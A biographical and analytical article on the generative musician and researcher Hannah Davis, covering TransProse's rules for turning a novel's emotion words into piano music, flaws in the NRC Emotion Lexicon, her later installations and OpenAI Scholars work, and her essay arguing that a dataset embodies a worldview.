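# Hannah Davis: generative music, data art and research

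## How did Hannah Davis come to generative music, and how does TransProse work?

Hannah Davis is an American programmer, generative musician and researcher. Her first well-known work is TransProse, a program she and the computer scientist Saif Mohammad presented in 2014. It turns the emotion words in a novel into a short piano piece. Orchestral and film projects followed. In 2018 the AI company OpenAI paid her and seven others to study deep learning for three months as OpenAI Scholars. She later wrote "A Dataset Is a Worldview", an essay on the data behind machine learning. As a co-founder of the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, she has worked since 2020 on Long COVID, illness that lasts for months or years after a COVID-19 infection.

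### From grammar to emotion

Davis studied international relations and later spent time in Ghana, though published evidence for both is thin and seems to come from a chapter about her in *The Artist in the Machine*, Arthur I. Miller's 2019 book on computers and creativity. Her master's degree from New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, which she finished in 2013, is better documented.

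For a class project there, she translated the grammar of novels into sound. "Hemingway was really short and staccato," she recalled in Inside Science's *Your Favorite Novel Is Now A Soundtrack* (2014). Sentence rhythm is fairly easy to turn into sound, since a short sentence can become a short musical phrase. Emotion is harder, because a program first needs a way to detect that a passage is sad. Davis found one in the work of Mohammad, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada (NRC), who had helped compile a list of about 14,000 words and the emotions people associate with them.

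The project became her thesis. In *Transprose*, her statement for the 2013 thesis show, Davis asked whether a program could compose music that feels much like the novel it is based on. The program then analysed structure and grammar as well as emotion. The 2014 version no longer analyses grammar, and emotion words determine nearly everything in the music.

In generative music, a person designs a system of rules or a trained model that produces the music, instead of writing it note by note. Davis and Mohammad (2014), in *Generating Music from Literature*, credit Brian Eno with the term. The rules can come from almost anywhere. The abstract of Davis's 2018 talk at Strange Loop, a programming conference, lists procedures, biological behaviours and linguistic systems, and adds emotion as the pattern she works from.

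She needed sentiment analysis, the automatic estimation of the attitude or emotion that a text expresses. Many sentiment analysis programs learn from a dataset, a collection of examples used to train or test a machine-learning model. Each example usually has a label, a category or value assigned by a person or another program. TransProse looks words up in an emotion lexicon instead of learning from labeled examples. The lexicon is a list of words, each labeled with the emotions people associate with it.

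### How the lexicon came about

Mohammad and his colleague Peter Turney crowdsourced the NRC Emotion Lexicon by splitting the job into thousands of small tasks for online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2013) describes a typical task. The worker saw a word such as "startle" and first picked the closest in meaning from four others. This question established which sense of the word to rate, and it caught people who did not know the word or were clicking at random. The worker then rated how strongly the word was associated with each of the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation), and how positive and how negative it was.

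Five people did each task, and each earned 4 cents for about a minute's work, or roughly $2.40 an hour. After Mohammad and Turney threw out careless answers, 8,883 of the original 10,170 terms remained, with ratings from about 2,216 workers. The whole project cost about $2,100.

The wording of the question affected how often workers agreed. In a pilot on some 2,100 terms, one version asked which emotions a word "evokes" and another which emotions it is "associated" with. All five workers agreed in 55.8% of cases on the first and 61.0% on the second, so Mohammad and Turney kept the second. They suspect that "evokes" leads people to draw on their own histories. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective Use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020), a later guide by Mohammad, confirms that the goal was to record how speakers perceive a word, not what the individual worker felt on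 reading it. A program that uses the lexicon therefore measures how often an author chose words that English speakers connect with a feeling, which is a little different from the feeling of the novel itself.

Even with the better wording, agreement was modest. Mohammad and Turney report an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for anger and sadness, at 0.39, and lowest for anticipation, at 0.14. They point out that kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, as "no emotion" does here.

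The version that TransProse uses has about 14,000 words and no longer separates their senses. According to Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), each word carries the emotions of all its senses. "Shout" therefore counts the same in "a shout of rage" as in "give me a shout if you need any help".

### From novel to score

TransProse first divides a novel into four sections (beginning, early middle, late middle and end) and each section into four sub-sections. For each of the sixteen sub-sections, it calculates the emotion density, which is the share of words that the lexicon links to an emotion. It calculates one density for all eight emotions together and a separate one for each emotion, such as joy or anger.

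The piece is in C major if positive words outnumber negative ones across the whole book, and in C minor otherwise, because listeners tend to hear major keys as happier. Davis and Mohammad left out all other keys because researchers do not agree on whether, say, A minor and E minor convey different emotions.

Three melodies then play at the same time. One follows the overall emotion density, and the other two follow the most common and second most common emotions in the book. Davis and Mohammad chose three because two sounded thin and four or more sounded less cohesive.

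Each melody has its own octave, the band of twelve neighbouring piano keys in which it sits. For the overall melody, $M_o$, the octave depends on $JS$, the joy density of the novel minus its sadness density:

$$\mathrm{Oct}(M_o) = 4 + r\left(\frac{(JS - JS_{min}) \times (6-4)}{JS_{max} - JS_{min}}\right)$$

Here $JS_{min}$ and $JS_{max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in a collection of novels, and $r$ rounds to the nearest whole number. The saddest novels are assigned octave 4 and the most joyful octave 6. Each of the other two melodies is one octave above $M_o$ if its emotion is joy or trust, one below if it is anger, fear, sadness or disgust, and in the same octave if it is surprise or anticipation.

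Each of the sixteen sub-sections becomes one measure of four beats. TransProse splits the range between the novel's lowest and highest density into five equal bands. A sub-section in the lowest band gets one whole note, and the number of notes doubles with each higher band, up to sixteen sixteenth-notes in the top one. More emotional passages therefore sound busier.

To choose the pitches, the program cuts the sub-section into as many slices as the bar has notes and measures the density of each slice. The lower the density, the more consonant the pitch, meaning the more stable it sounds against the home note. From lowest density to highest, the pitches are C, G, E, A, D, F, B in C major and C, G, D♯, G♯, D, F, A♯ in C minor. In an 80,000-word novel, a sub-section has 5,000 words, so each note in the busiest kind of bar represents about 300 words.

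The four bars of each section then repeat, because without repetition the music sounded less cohesive. That makes 32 bars for a whole novel.

Tempo is the last setting. Davis and Mohammad treat anger and joy as active emotions, sadness as passive, and the other five as neutral. The activity score, $Act$, is the average density of the two active emotions minus the density of sadness, and it fixes the speed in beats per minute:

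$$\mathrm{tempo} = 40 + \frac{(Act - Act_{min}) \times (180-40)}{Act_{max} - Act_{min}}$$

They chose the limits of 40 and 180 subjectively. A free programming library called JFugue turns the finished specification into sound.

Davis and Mohammad print the opening of the *Peter Pan* specification, which partly matches their rules. The first four pitches are A, D, F and B, the last four steps of the C major order, so the density of emotion words is rising as the book begins. The note lengths fit less well, because the first bar mixes quarter-notes and eighth-notes, while the rule as written gives every note in a bar the same length. Either the program didn't follow the rule strictly or the example comes from a different version.

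### *Heart of Darkness*, worked through

In Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* negative words outnumber positive ones, so the piece is in C minor. Its joy-minus-sadness score is −0.0060. Davis and Mohammad do not print the bounds for this score, but their table of nine novels runs from −0.0080 (*The Road*) to 0.0080 (*Anne of Green Gables*). With those as the extremes,

$$4 + r\left(\frac{(-0.0060 + 0.0080) \times 2}{0.0160}\right) = 4 + r(0.25) = 4.$$

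The overall melody is in octave 4, matching the table. The same bounds give the right octave for the other eight novels, although *Peter Pan* falls exactly halfway between two octaves and gets the higher one only because halves round up. The leading emotions of *Heart of Darkness*, fear and sadness, are both negative, so the other two melodies drop to octave 3. Davis and Mohammad report that the piece opens with only a few notes and grows busier as the tension builds.

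The tempo does not come out as printed. Davis and Mohammad give −0.002 and 0.017 as the lowest and highest activity scores in their collection, and *Heart of Darkness* scores 0.005. The formula then yields

$$40 + \frac{0.007 \times 140}{0.019} \approx 92$$

beats per minute, but the table has 122. Recalculating the other novels shows that this is no isolated slip. With an upper bound of 0.010 in place of 0.017, the published tempos fall into place:

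| Novel | Activity score | Published tempo | Recalculated, upper bound 0.017 | Recalculated, upper bound 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 0.010 | 180 | 128 | 180 |
| *Peter Pan* | 0.010 | 180 | 128 | 180 |
| *A Clockwork Orange* | 0.009 | 171 | 121 | 168 |
| *Lord of the Flies* | 0.008 | 151 | 114 | 157 |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | 0.007 | 150 | 106 | 145 |
| *The Little Prince* | 0.006 | 133 | 99 | 133 |
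| *To Kill a Mockingbird* | 0.006 | 132 | 99 | 133 |
| *Heart of Darkness* | 0.005 | 122 | 92 | 122 |
| *The Road* | −0.002 | 42 | 40 | 40 |

Rounding the activity scores to three decimals would explain the small differences that remain, since a rounding error of 0.0005 changes the tempo by nearly 6 beats per minute. So the formula seems right and the printed bound wrong, perhaps because of a misprint or because the bound belongs to a different collection of books. The paper is also inconsistent about *Lord of the Flies*, which the text puts above 170 beats per minute and the table at 151. Neither error affects how the pieces sound, but anyone who rebuilt TransProse from the printed numbers would get slower music. The 32 bars of *Heart of Darkness* last about 63 seconds at 122 beats per minute, and would last about 83 seconds at 92.

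### Does the music carry the feeling of the book?

Davis and Mohammad offer case studies and comparison clips as evidence. The case studies compare the pieces with what readers know of the books. The piece for *Peter Pan* is light and quick, while the one for *The Road* is low and slow. The piece for *A Clockwork Orange* is mostly chaotic but becomes orderly near the end, when the main character undergoes therapy. The comparison clips try two or four melodies, tempos and octaves outside the chosen limits, or C minor for a cheerful novel. Davis and Mohammad found most of these alternatives less effective.

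They judged all of this by ear, knowing which book they were listening to. Some of their reasoning is also nearly circular. *Peter Pan* is in a major key because the program puts books with many positive words in a major key, so its cheerful sound mostly confirms that major keys sound cheerful. They left for future work tests in which listeners would judge the music's quality and the emotions it evoked. No such test seems to have appeared since.

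The nearest substitute is a study of other software, *Emotions perceived and emotions experienced in response to computer-generated music*, in which 30 people heard 20 generated excerpts of about 16 seconds each. The emotions they perceived mostly matched what earlier research predicts from features such as mode (major or minor), tempo and pitch height, and the last two had a strong influence. This is decent support for the second half of TransProse, the step from musical settings to a perceived emotion, but it doesn't test the first half, the step from word counts to the feeling of a novel. Playing people several pieces and asking which book each belongs to would be a fairly cheap way to test both.

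The table of nine novels gives some reason to doubt the first half. Only four of the eight emotions reach the top two places, and they do so in just three pairings, so at this coarse level TransProse sorts the novels into three kinds. Fear and sadness lead in four books, all in C minor. Trust and joy lead in three and trust and fear in two, all in C major.

Trust ranks first on its own in four of the nine books, including *Alice in Wonderland*, where most readers would not expect it. The lexicon may partly explain this. In the version that Mohammad and Turney analysed, trust and joy were the most common emotions, each attached to 16% of terms, compared with 6% for surprise. TransProse compares the raw densities without correcting for this difference, which favours trust over surprise in any book.

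### Errors in the lexicon

Some of those words probably should not be listed under trust. In *Hell Hath No Fury?*, Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) went through the lexicon and found "abacus", "architecture" and "cabinet" under trust, "mosque" under anger, and "lesbian" under disgust and sadness. "Tree" is listed under six of the eight emotions, which is a problem for a novel set on a jungle river, and "blackness" is listed under fear and sadness, the two leading emotions in *Heart of Darkness*. Davis and Mohammad give no counts for single words, so it is impossible to say whether such words changed any of the results.

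Zad and colleagues attribute some of the faults to the lexicon's lack of parts of speech, so "console" is labelled with sadness even when it means a piece of furniture. They guess that this kind of ambiguity affects about a third of the entries with an emotion. Other labels fit only in a particular context, and a few hundred look like errors or prejudice. The researchers also criticise the questionnaire for having workers rate how much a word went with an emotion but not how much it didn't, which may have encouraged them to find a link.

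They began the repair with the 4,463 words that had at least one emotion and split them by part of speech into 6,166 entries. They compared these with two other word databases, then checked every entry by hand. 3,686 entries kept or gained an emotion, and 2,480 became neutral. They tested the corrected labels by running an existing emotion detector on sentences from fairy tales. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of true emotions it found, rose from 0.435 with the original labels to 0.484 with the corrected ones.

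The gain is real but small. The test provides little evidence about the trust problem, because the fairy-tale sentences have no labels for trust or anticipation and Zad and colleagues had to drop both. The errors also affect some TransProse rules more than others. Octave and tempo depend on how a novel compares with other novels, so an error that inflates every book's scores about equally does little harm there. The same error can change the key, which depends on a fixed threshold, and the choice of leading emotions, which depends on how the eight lists compare with each other.

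A wrong label does little harm in a piano piece, but the same list has other uses. Its home page, *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2011), mentions depression detection and hate-speech detection. Mohammad (2022) warns in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* that careless use can lead to inferences that directly harm people. Labels of this kind later became a main subject of Davis's own writing.

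### Reception

TransProse quickly drew mostly favorable press in the spring of 2014. TIME thought the first pieces did a decent job of embodying the spirit of a story. CIO's *AI system reads novels, writes music for them* was less enthusiastic, calling the *Sherlock Holmes* piece pretty but "fairly bland" and the *Heart of Darkness* piece brooding but "not exactly a moving work". It also wrongly described TransProse as an AI system that researchers had trained, when people had written all its rules by hand.

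VICE's *TransProse Turns Your Favorite Novels Into Original Music Scores* raised a more basic objection. The frequency of emotion words may be objective, but emotion is not, since one reader may find a book sad and another may find it peaceful. VICE also noted that TransProse had used the English translation of Haruki Murakami's *Norwegian Wood*, and that the Japanese original would probably have produced different music. That seems right, because the program responds to vocabulary, which the translator chooses.

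Davis and Mohammad had already conceded much of this. "A sentence isn't just the sum of words," Mohammad told Inside Science, and Davis named *1984* and *Brave New World* as difficult books for the method. Her best example was *A Clockwork Orange*, whose narrator does terrible things and talks about them happily. The results support her. The piece is in C minor, with fear and sadness as the leading emotions, but the book's joy and sadness densities are almost equal, so the overall melody is in the same middle octave as that of *The Little Prince*.

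"We don't claim to be making beautiful music at this point," Davis wrote to CIO, but she thought the attempt to carry a novel's basic emotions into music had been "pretty successful". She told TIME that the program was "a first iteration" and that she wanted to add more instruments and longer pieces.

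## What did she make after TransProse, and what did she do as an OpenAI Scholar?

Davis had told TIME that she wanted to use more instruments and make longer pieces, and in 2016 a consulting firm gave her the chance to do both. Over the next three years she moved from text to pictures and live speech, and began to make her own datasets.

### An orchestra at the Louvre

Accenture Strategy, part of a professional services company, sponsored *Symphonologie*, a three-movement orchestral work that drew on the emotion words in business and technology journalism. According to Accenture (2016), a 50-piece orchestra played it for a private audience inside the Louvre's glass pyramid on 20 September 2016. Musical Chairs, a classical music website, gives the date as 23 September, but the 20th is almost certainly right because Accenture announced the performance that day. Cannes Lions (2017), the advertising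 awards festival, counts 52 players.

The raw material was a collection of articles on topics such as cybersecurity and the Internet of Things. SHOOT, a trade magazine, reports more than 600 articles and nearly 250,000 words, while Consulting Magazine's *Accenture updates the laser light show for the digital age* (2016) reports 600 pages of articles. Either is possible, since 250,000 words would be about 400 per article or per page. TransProse turned the emotion words in the articles into melodies, much as it had done with novels.

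The French composer Mathieu Lamboley then looked for motifs in this output, tried them as simple piano demos and wrote the symphony around them. "He could comprehend the whole piece and find the motifs that really worked," Davis said in Musical Chairs' report. Rare Volume, a New York design company, added visuals, some prepared from the same emotion data and others triggered live by the orchestra's playing.

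Lamboley probably wrote most of the finished music. Under the 2014 rules, TransProse turns a text of any length into 32 bars, usually a minute or two of piano music. Davis may have run the articles in many batches, but someone still had to turn short piano melodies into three orchestral movements. Accenture called the generated patterns "inspiration" for the score.

That makes it hard to say how far the symphony reflects the articles. The last movement leaves the listener with the sense of "a promising landscape" of new technology and business thinking, which suits a company that sells advice on both. None of the accounts gives the emotion densities, which would show whether the journalism was equally hopeful. The lexicon's errors may also matter more here than in fiction. For example, it lists "architecture" under trust, and writers on computer systems use that word often.

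### From text to film and landscapes

Davis also wanted to score films with a program. In the abstract for her 2018 Strange Loop talk, *Generating Music From Emotion (and other experiments)*, she promised to explain recent work on generating music from video and film, and asked how to think about emotion as "a chronological structure". TransProse already follows a novel's emotions in order, but a film score also has to change when the scene does. TransProse also depends on a word list, which a program could apply to a film's dialogue but not to a silent shot of an empty beach.

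Her profiles throughout 2018 describe the film project as work in progress. *Hannah Davis*, her 2019 profile for the Berlin digital arts festival transmediale, doesn't mention it, and no finished version seems to have appeared. Other people have since built similar systems. *Video-based Music Generation* (2026), a thesis, presents EMSYNC, a free program that generates music to match a video's emotion and rhythm.

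Meanwhile, Davis had started working with images. In 2017 she won a fellowship from AI Grant, which funded various machine-learning projects and lists hers as "creating a dataset of sceneries that evoke different emotional responses". A model trained on such a dataset might estimate the mood of a film shot, though her profiles mention the two projects without connecting them. She was working on both during her spring 2018 residency at New York University, according to NYU Tisch's *Hannah Davis*.

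### The OpenAI Scholars programme

That summer she was one of the first eight OpenAI Scholars and studied deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. OpenAI (2018) said it wanted the programme to improve diversity "in the field at large" and argued that AI would benefit everyone only if a wider range of people built it. The existing fellowships and residencies took longer and expected some experience of machine learning. Many people with families could not move to the San Francisco area for them, so OpenAI let the Scholars work remotely.

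Applicants had to belong to a group underrepresented in science and engineering, be allowed to work in the United States, and live in a US time zone. They needed to know Python and enough calculus and linear algebra to follow two introductory articles, but did not need a PhD. More than 700 people applied for the eight places.

Each scholar received $7,500 a month for three months, plus $25,000 in credits for renting computers from Amazon Web Services. Each also had a video call with a mentor for at least an hour a week. In return, the scholars had to study full-time, publish a weekly blog post and finish an open-source project. Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* describes weeks of about 40 hours, with basic skills first and a research project afterwards.

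Another scholar's project gives an idea of what three months allowed. In *deephypebot*, Nadja Rhodes, writing as iconix (2018), describes a program that generates comments on songs. She began with about 80,000 links to music blog posts, threw out most of them and split the remaining 20,000 or so posts into about 104,500 sentences. She used these to train a neural network that took a song's attributes into account. She still chose by hand which comments to publish. Collecting and cleaning the data took her all summer, which a friend doing a bioscience PhD likened to one or two first-year laboratory rotations.

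OpenAI introduced Davis as a generative musician and researcher who was working on a way to score films, had become interested in "subjective data" and was creating datasets for machine learning. It described all eight scholars as newcomers to the field, which was only partly true of Davis, who already held a grant for a machine-learning dataset.

Much less is known about what she built. OpenAI reported that all eight scholars had completed final projects and invited the public to see them at its offices on 20 September 2018, but its page on the projects no longer describes hers. Plushcap, a website that catalogues company videos, lists her talk from that day as "Generating Emotional Landscapes". Her code and weekly posts do not seem to be available, and the surviving accounts do not include the type of model or the number of pictures. Years later, she told the cardiologist Eric Topol on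 a podcast that she had worked on "translating data sets of landscapes into emotional landscapes". The talk's title and this remark fit the subject of her 2017 grant, but they do not show that she used the same dataset.

### Subjective data

Four profiles of her from 2018 include nearly the same sentence, probably written by her, tracing her interest in subjective data to her work on emotions in AI. The earliest profile is from the NYU residency, so she was using the term before she became an OpenAI Scholar.

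Davis uses "subjective data" for data whose labels depend on who is judging, as they would in a dataset of emotional scenery. If two people disagree about whether a photograph contains a boat, a third can usually settle the matter by looking, but that doesn't work if they disagree about whether the lake looks peaceful or lonely. Asking a hundred more people would only show which answer is most common among them, and one person may answer differently on another day.

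The lexicon behind TransProse had a milder form of the same difficulty. Mohammad and Turney could ask what people associate with a word instead of what it "evokes", and speakers of a language largely share those associations. A dataset of sceneries that *evoke* emotions has to record people's emotional responses, which are more personal.

Landscapes are also an awkward choice for conveying emotion. In *Emotional Landscape Image Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Park and Lee (2020) set out to generate landscapes that match a given emotion. They considered this harder than generating other emotional images because landscapes have no main object to make the emotion easier to recognise.

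People still agree more than this might suggest. For *Level of agreement between emotions generated by artificial intelligence and human evaluation* (2024), researchers used the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA to make 20 artistic landscapes, each in four versions meant to evoke contentment, amusement, fear or sadness. When 61 observers classified the 80 pictures by emotion, agreement was generally good, and better for the negative emotions than the positive ones. But the researchers concluded that judgements of emotion are inherently subjective.

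For a project like Davis's, the agreement suggests that a model can learn something real about how landscapes affect people, at least when the emotions are as far apart as contentment and fear. Ordinary photographs, which aren't designed to evoke a particular emotion, would probably be harder. And if a dataset keeps only the most popular label for each picture, a model trained on it gets no information about viewers who felt something else.

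### The Laughing Room

Davis designed the algorithm for *The Laughing Room*, an installation conceived by Jonny Sun, a writer and illustrator who was then a doctoral student at MIT. The installation occupied a glass-walled room at the public library in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 16 to 18 November 2018. Visitors sat on couches and talked in what looked like a sitcom set, and loudspeakers played recorded laughter whenever the algorithm rated a remark as funny. Screens in an MIT library showed the scene live.

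In the Harvard Gazette's *Funny, creepy, or both?* (2018), Sun called the laugh track a "real-world metaphor" for social media feeds whose algorithms use people's emotional reactions to decide what they see. Visitors who learned what set off the laughter could begin performing to trigger it, much as people shape a post to get attention online.

MIT News' *Inside "The Laughing Room"* reports that Davis said at a public discussion that she had collected stand-up routines from YouTube and used them to train the algorithm to separate a joke's setup from its punchline. In the room, a laptop displayed each sentence the program recognised, with a percentage for how funny it was. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Please Laugh* (2018), a score above 50% set off laughter, higher scores made it stronger, and the best remarks also got applause.

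Accounts differ on what the program analysed. Arts at MIT's *The Laughing Room* mentions vocal inflections, but Nikhil Dharmaraj, a research assistant on the project, told the Crimson that the neural network examined the structure of sentences. Davis spoke of timing, syllables and repetition. The program probably relied mainly on words, since it used transcripts and scored each sentence, but it may also have used some timing information. metaLAB's *The Laughing Room* (2018), from the Harvard group that helped create the work, says the algorithm would find "the patterns that precede laughter". If so, the recorded audiences' laughter in effect labelled the data, and the program learned what had made those particular crowds laugh.

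Davis used only routines by women and people of colour, to keep misogyny and racism out of the program's sense of humour. "What you feed into the model is what it understands in terms of values," she told the Crimson. Sun called this a small way to "filter out or undo" a traditionally white and male system. It was a sensible first step but no guarantee, since a comedian from any group can tell a cruel joke. The team also blocked a list of words that some people might find offensive. The Crimson's reporter tried some crude jokes and got no laughs, but a few failed jokes cannot show whether either precaution worked.

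The Crimson found that the program sometimes played laughter when nobody had joked and stayed silent after a punchline. The Harvard Gazette described a visitor who set off chuckles by remarking on the brightness of the camera lights. One likely reason for these mistakes is that Davis trained the program on rehearsed monologues, while visitors were making conversation, where much of the humour depends on who is speaking and what somebody said a minute earlier. The team could not easily check this. Matthew Battles, metaLAB's associate director, pointed out that nobody could see exactly what the algorithm was responding to.

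The mistakes did little harm in an artwork, and may have helped. Sun estimated that half the visitors found the room fun and half found it creepy. One visitor, Henry Scott, told MIT News he felt that "it was laughing at us". Sarah Newman, a researcher at metaLAB, was more struck by the real laughter that followed the recorded laughter.

Sun called the weekend a "pilot", and the team planned to show the work again at MIT in May 2019, though it is unclear whether they did. Davis was still making music around this time. IADAS's *Hannah Davis*, a profile from a digital arts academy she joined in 2019, mentions an album she was recording with generative techniques. But data had also become a subject of her work. In September 2019 she gave a talk at the Library of Congress, which she expanded into "A Dataset Is a Worldview". *On subjective data, why datasets should expire, & data sabotage* (2020),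 a post on the forum MetaFilter, shared it the following March.

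## What does she argue about the data used in machine learning?

Davis almost certainly gave the talk at a one-day meeting on 20 September 2019. The meeting brought together 75 people who work with cultural collections, according to the Library of Congress' *Machine Learning + Libraries Summit*. Wu (2019), in *Attending the Machine Learning + Libraries Summit at the Library of Congress*, lists her as an "Independent Research Artist" in the session on future possibilities and challenges. The subtitle of the later essay mentions "data sabotage", which ordinarily means deliberately spoiling the data a system learns from, but the articles that quote the essay don't include how Davis uses the phrase.

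### A dataset as a worldview

According to FlowingData's *dataset as worldview* (2020), Davis had been working with an unnamed model for a while before she realised that the data behind it was flawed. This led her to the idea that "a dataset is a worldview", and she writes that the idea has informed all her work since.

She means the worldview of three groups of people. The first collects the data and so decides what to include. The second labels it, sometimes unknowingly and sometimes through a service such as Mechanical Turk, which has "its own demographic biases". The third designs the categories and so decides which labels are possible. She adds that in many cases these are corporations whose motives are "directly incompatible with a high quality of life".

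The emotion lexicon behind TransProse fits this description well. The program cannot classify a novel as nostalgic, however carefully the online workers answered, because nostalgia was not one of the emotions they could choose.

Davis also objects to treating datasets as "ground truth", the reference values that developers take to be correct when they train and test a model. TechCentral.ie's *Checking AI bias is a job for the humans* (2020) quotes her complaint that both the algorithms and their creators do this. The practice hides errors, because a model that reproduces a wrong label is marked correct.

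A widely used mushroom dataset shows how this happens. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, explain that its labels came from a field guide, and that mushrooms of unknown edibility were classed as poisonous. This is sensible advice for anyone picking mushrooms, but the dataset doesn't record which ones were unknown, so a model is now marked correct for classifying them as poisonous. Nobody was careless or prejudiced here, which fits Davis's warning that it is "easy to accidentally cause harm" by collecting and labelling data.

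As a remedy, Davis argues that "our datasets can and should have expiration dates." Datasets are expensive to make, so people keep using them for a long time, and she sees no reason a changing society should be held to the values of the past. Her example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first presented in 2009, where a search for "cell phone" returns flip phones.

The example is memorable, but it has little to do with values. A flip phone from 2009 is still correctly labelled a cell phone, but most people now carry a different kind. Other labels do age because attitudes change, and some were bad from the start. Expiry dates would help with outdated phones and attitudes, but if a label was wrong on the day of release, they would only limit how long it stays in use.

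### What "worldview" adds to "bias"

Researchers already called skewed data "biased", a term that is useful in practice because it suggests a gap between the data and some correct value, which people can try to measure and close. If a collection of faces has too few dark-skinned people, for example, its makers can add more.

Davis's word is more useful when the fault lies in the categories. The AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen made this case at length in *Excavating AI*, an essay dated 19 September 2019, the day before Davis's talk. They argue that much of the discussion of bias "misses the mark" because there is no neutral position from which to build training data. They divide a dataset into its overall taxonomy, its individual classes and its labelled images, and find political assumptions in all three.

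One of their examples is the Library of Congress, where Davis spoke. It once classified books on LGBTQ themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes", and changed this in 1972 after a campaign by a task force of the American Library Association. The problem was the heading, so buying a more balanced selection of books would not have fixed it.

IBM ran into the same limit with its "Diversity in Faces" dataset. After critics showed that its software often failed to recognise darker-skinned faces, the company collected almost a million photographs and aimed for an even spread of skin tone, facial structure, age and gender. Crawford and Paglen point out that the dataset still allowed only two genders, and that three Mechanical Turk workers guessed each person's age and gender from a photograph. IBM may well have reduced the bias its critics measured, but it left the categories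 largely unexamined.

"Worldview" has weaknesses too. If every dataset has a worldview, the word alone does not distinguish good datasets from bad ones, or show how much damage a particular choice did. It also suggests that the people behind a dataset share an outlook. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet, according to Högberg and colleagues, and they are very unlikely to have shared one. But they were only asked to confirm whether a given concept was present in an image. The people who wrote the list of concepts had far more influence than any worker, so Davis's three groups do not have equal influence.

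The milder term "data settings" avoids some of this. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) borrows it from the media scholar Yanni Loukissas, who treats data as a guide to local knowledge. The term ties a dataset to the place and people that produced it without implying that those people think alike. Davis's version contains an accusation that this one lacks, which may be why hers is easier to remember.

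### Evidence beyond one person's experience

Davis wrote from her own practice, so her essay could show how a conscientious developer comes to distrust her data, but not how widespread the problem was. Crawford and Paglen had spent two years looking at hundreds of image collections, and their main example was ImageNet, which has more than 14 million labelled images.

They found 2,833 subcategories of "person" in it. The largest were "gal", "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer", and in these they saw "the outlines of a worldview". Others were insults or judgements about character, such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac". One photograph labelled "kleptomaniac" showed a young woman lying on a beach towel. A photograph of someone on a beach can't show that she steals, so better labelling would not fix the category.

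They also trained a model, ImageNet Roulette, on the person categories alone and let people upload their own pictures to it. It often returned the offensive labels. This showed that a model can learn such categories and apply them to strangers, though they built this one to demonstrate that. Developers mostly used ImageNet to recognise objects, and its annual competition left out the person categories.

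Striking examples may not be typical, so a systematic study is much better evidence for Davis's complaint that people treat datasets as objective. For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna gathered about 500 computer-vision datasets and analysed the publications behind 114 of them. They found that the creators tended to value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over an account of their own position, and work on models over work on data. Because the study relies on what creators wrote, it reveals more about their stated priorities than about how the resulting models behaved.

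### Emotions and measurements

Davis came to this subject through emotion, where her argument is strongest. Crawford and Paglen describe JAFFE, a 1998 dataset of photographs in which ten Japanese women make seven facial expressions, one neutral and six for particular emotions. To use it as ground truth, a developer has to accept that six emotions are enough and that a face reliably shows what a person feels. The developer also has to overlook that the women were acting. A bigger dataset of the same kind would repeat all these assumptions.

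Högberg and colleagues extend the argument to physical measurement. They describe researchers who trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The researchers then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader classes, trained a new model, and got 92%. Neither set is the true one, and someone choosing a landing site for a rover has to decide whether the finer distinctions are worth the extra errors.

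Another of their cases is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before it appeared and another from after. They probably left out some recent craters because nobody had photographed the spot before the impact.

These choices affect the results, but calling them a worldview stretches the word. A crater formed on some date whether or not a spacecraft was overhead, and an earlier photograph could settle when, but no photograph could settle a disagreement about the mood of a lake. It usually helps to report the choices behind measurements so that users can judge whether they fit the task. For data about emotions, somebody also has to decide whose responses count.

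When labellers disagree, the label is usually decided by majority vote. Högberg and colleagues would instead keep the disagreement as information, since some of it comes from culture or honest ambiguity rather than carelessness. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) goes further and proposes recording each labeller's reasons. For example, it suggests that a woman would be more likely to say that "It is dangerous to go outside" follows from "It is dark outside". A model trained only on the percentage of people who said yes can't learn which experience lies behind the answer.

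The same difficulty affects chatbots, whose developers use people's judgements of answers to shape the model's behaviour. Högberg and colleagues cite an early case in which OpenAI's researchers used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 and warned that this group was "clearly not representative" of everyone the model would affect. Davis's point about labellers applies here almost unchanged, because the preferences of a few dozen people influence what a very large number of users read.

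### What expiry dates would cost

Davis concedes that datasets are "hard, time-consuming, and expensive to make". The cost varies by dataset. At about $2,100, someone could afford to remake the emotion lexicon every few years. But Högberg and colleagues mention experienced neurologists who spent hours marking areas of brain images by hand, and few hospitals would want to repeat that work regularly.

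Replacing a dataset also makes results harder to compare. Accuracy in ImageNet's annual competition rose from 71.8% to 97.3% by 2017, and the rise is meaningful because the teams faced much the same test. If the photographs had been new every year, it would have been hard to tell whether the models had improved or the pictures had become easier. Recht and colleagues (2019), whom Högberg and colleagues quote, found that changing how ImageNet's images were sampled could alter accuracy "by a large amount", even when the images came from the same source.

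*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can get round this problem for benchmarks, the shared tests they use to compare models, by running the old models on the new questions. This takes fairly little compute. Retiring training data is harder, because an expiry date on a training set doesn't change the models that have already learned from it, and developers have to retrain those models to remove its influence.

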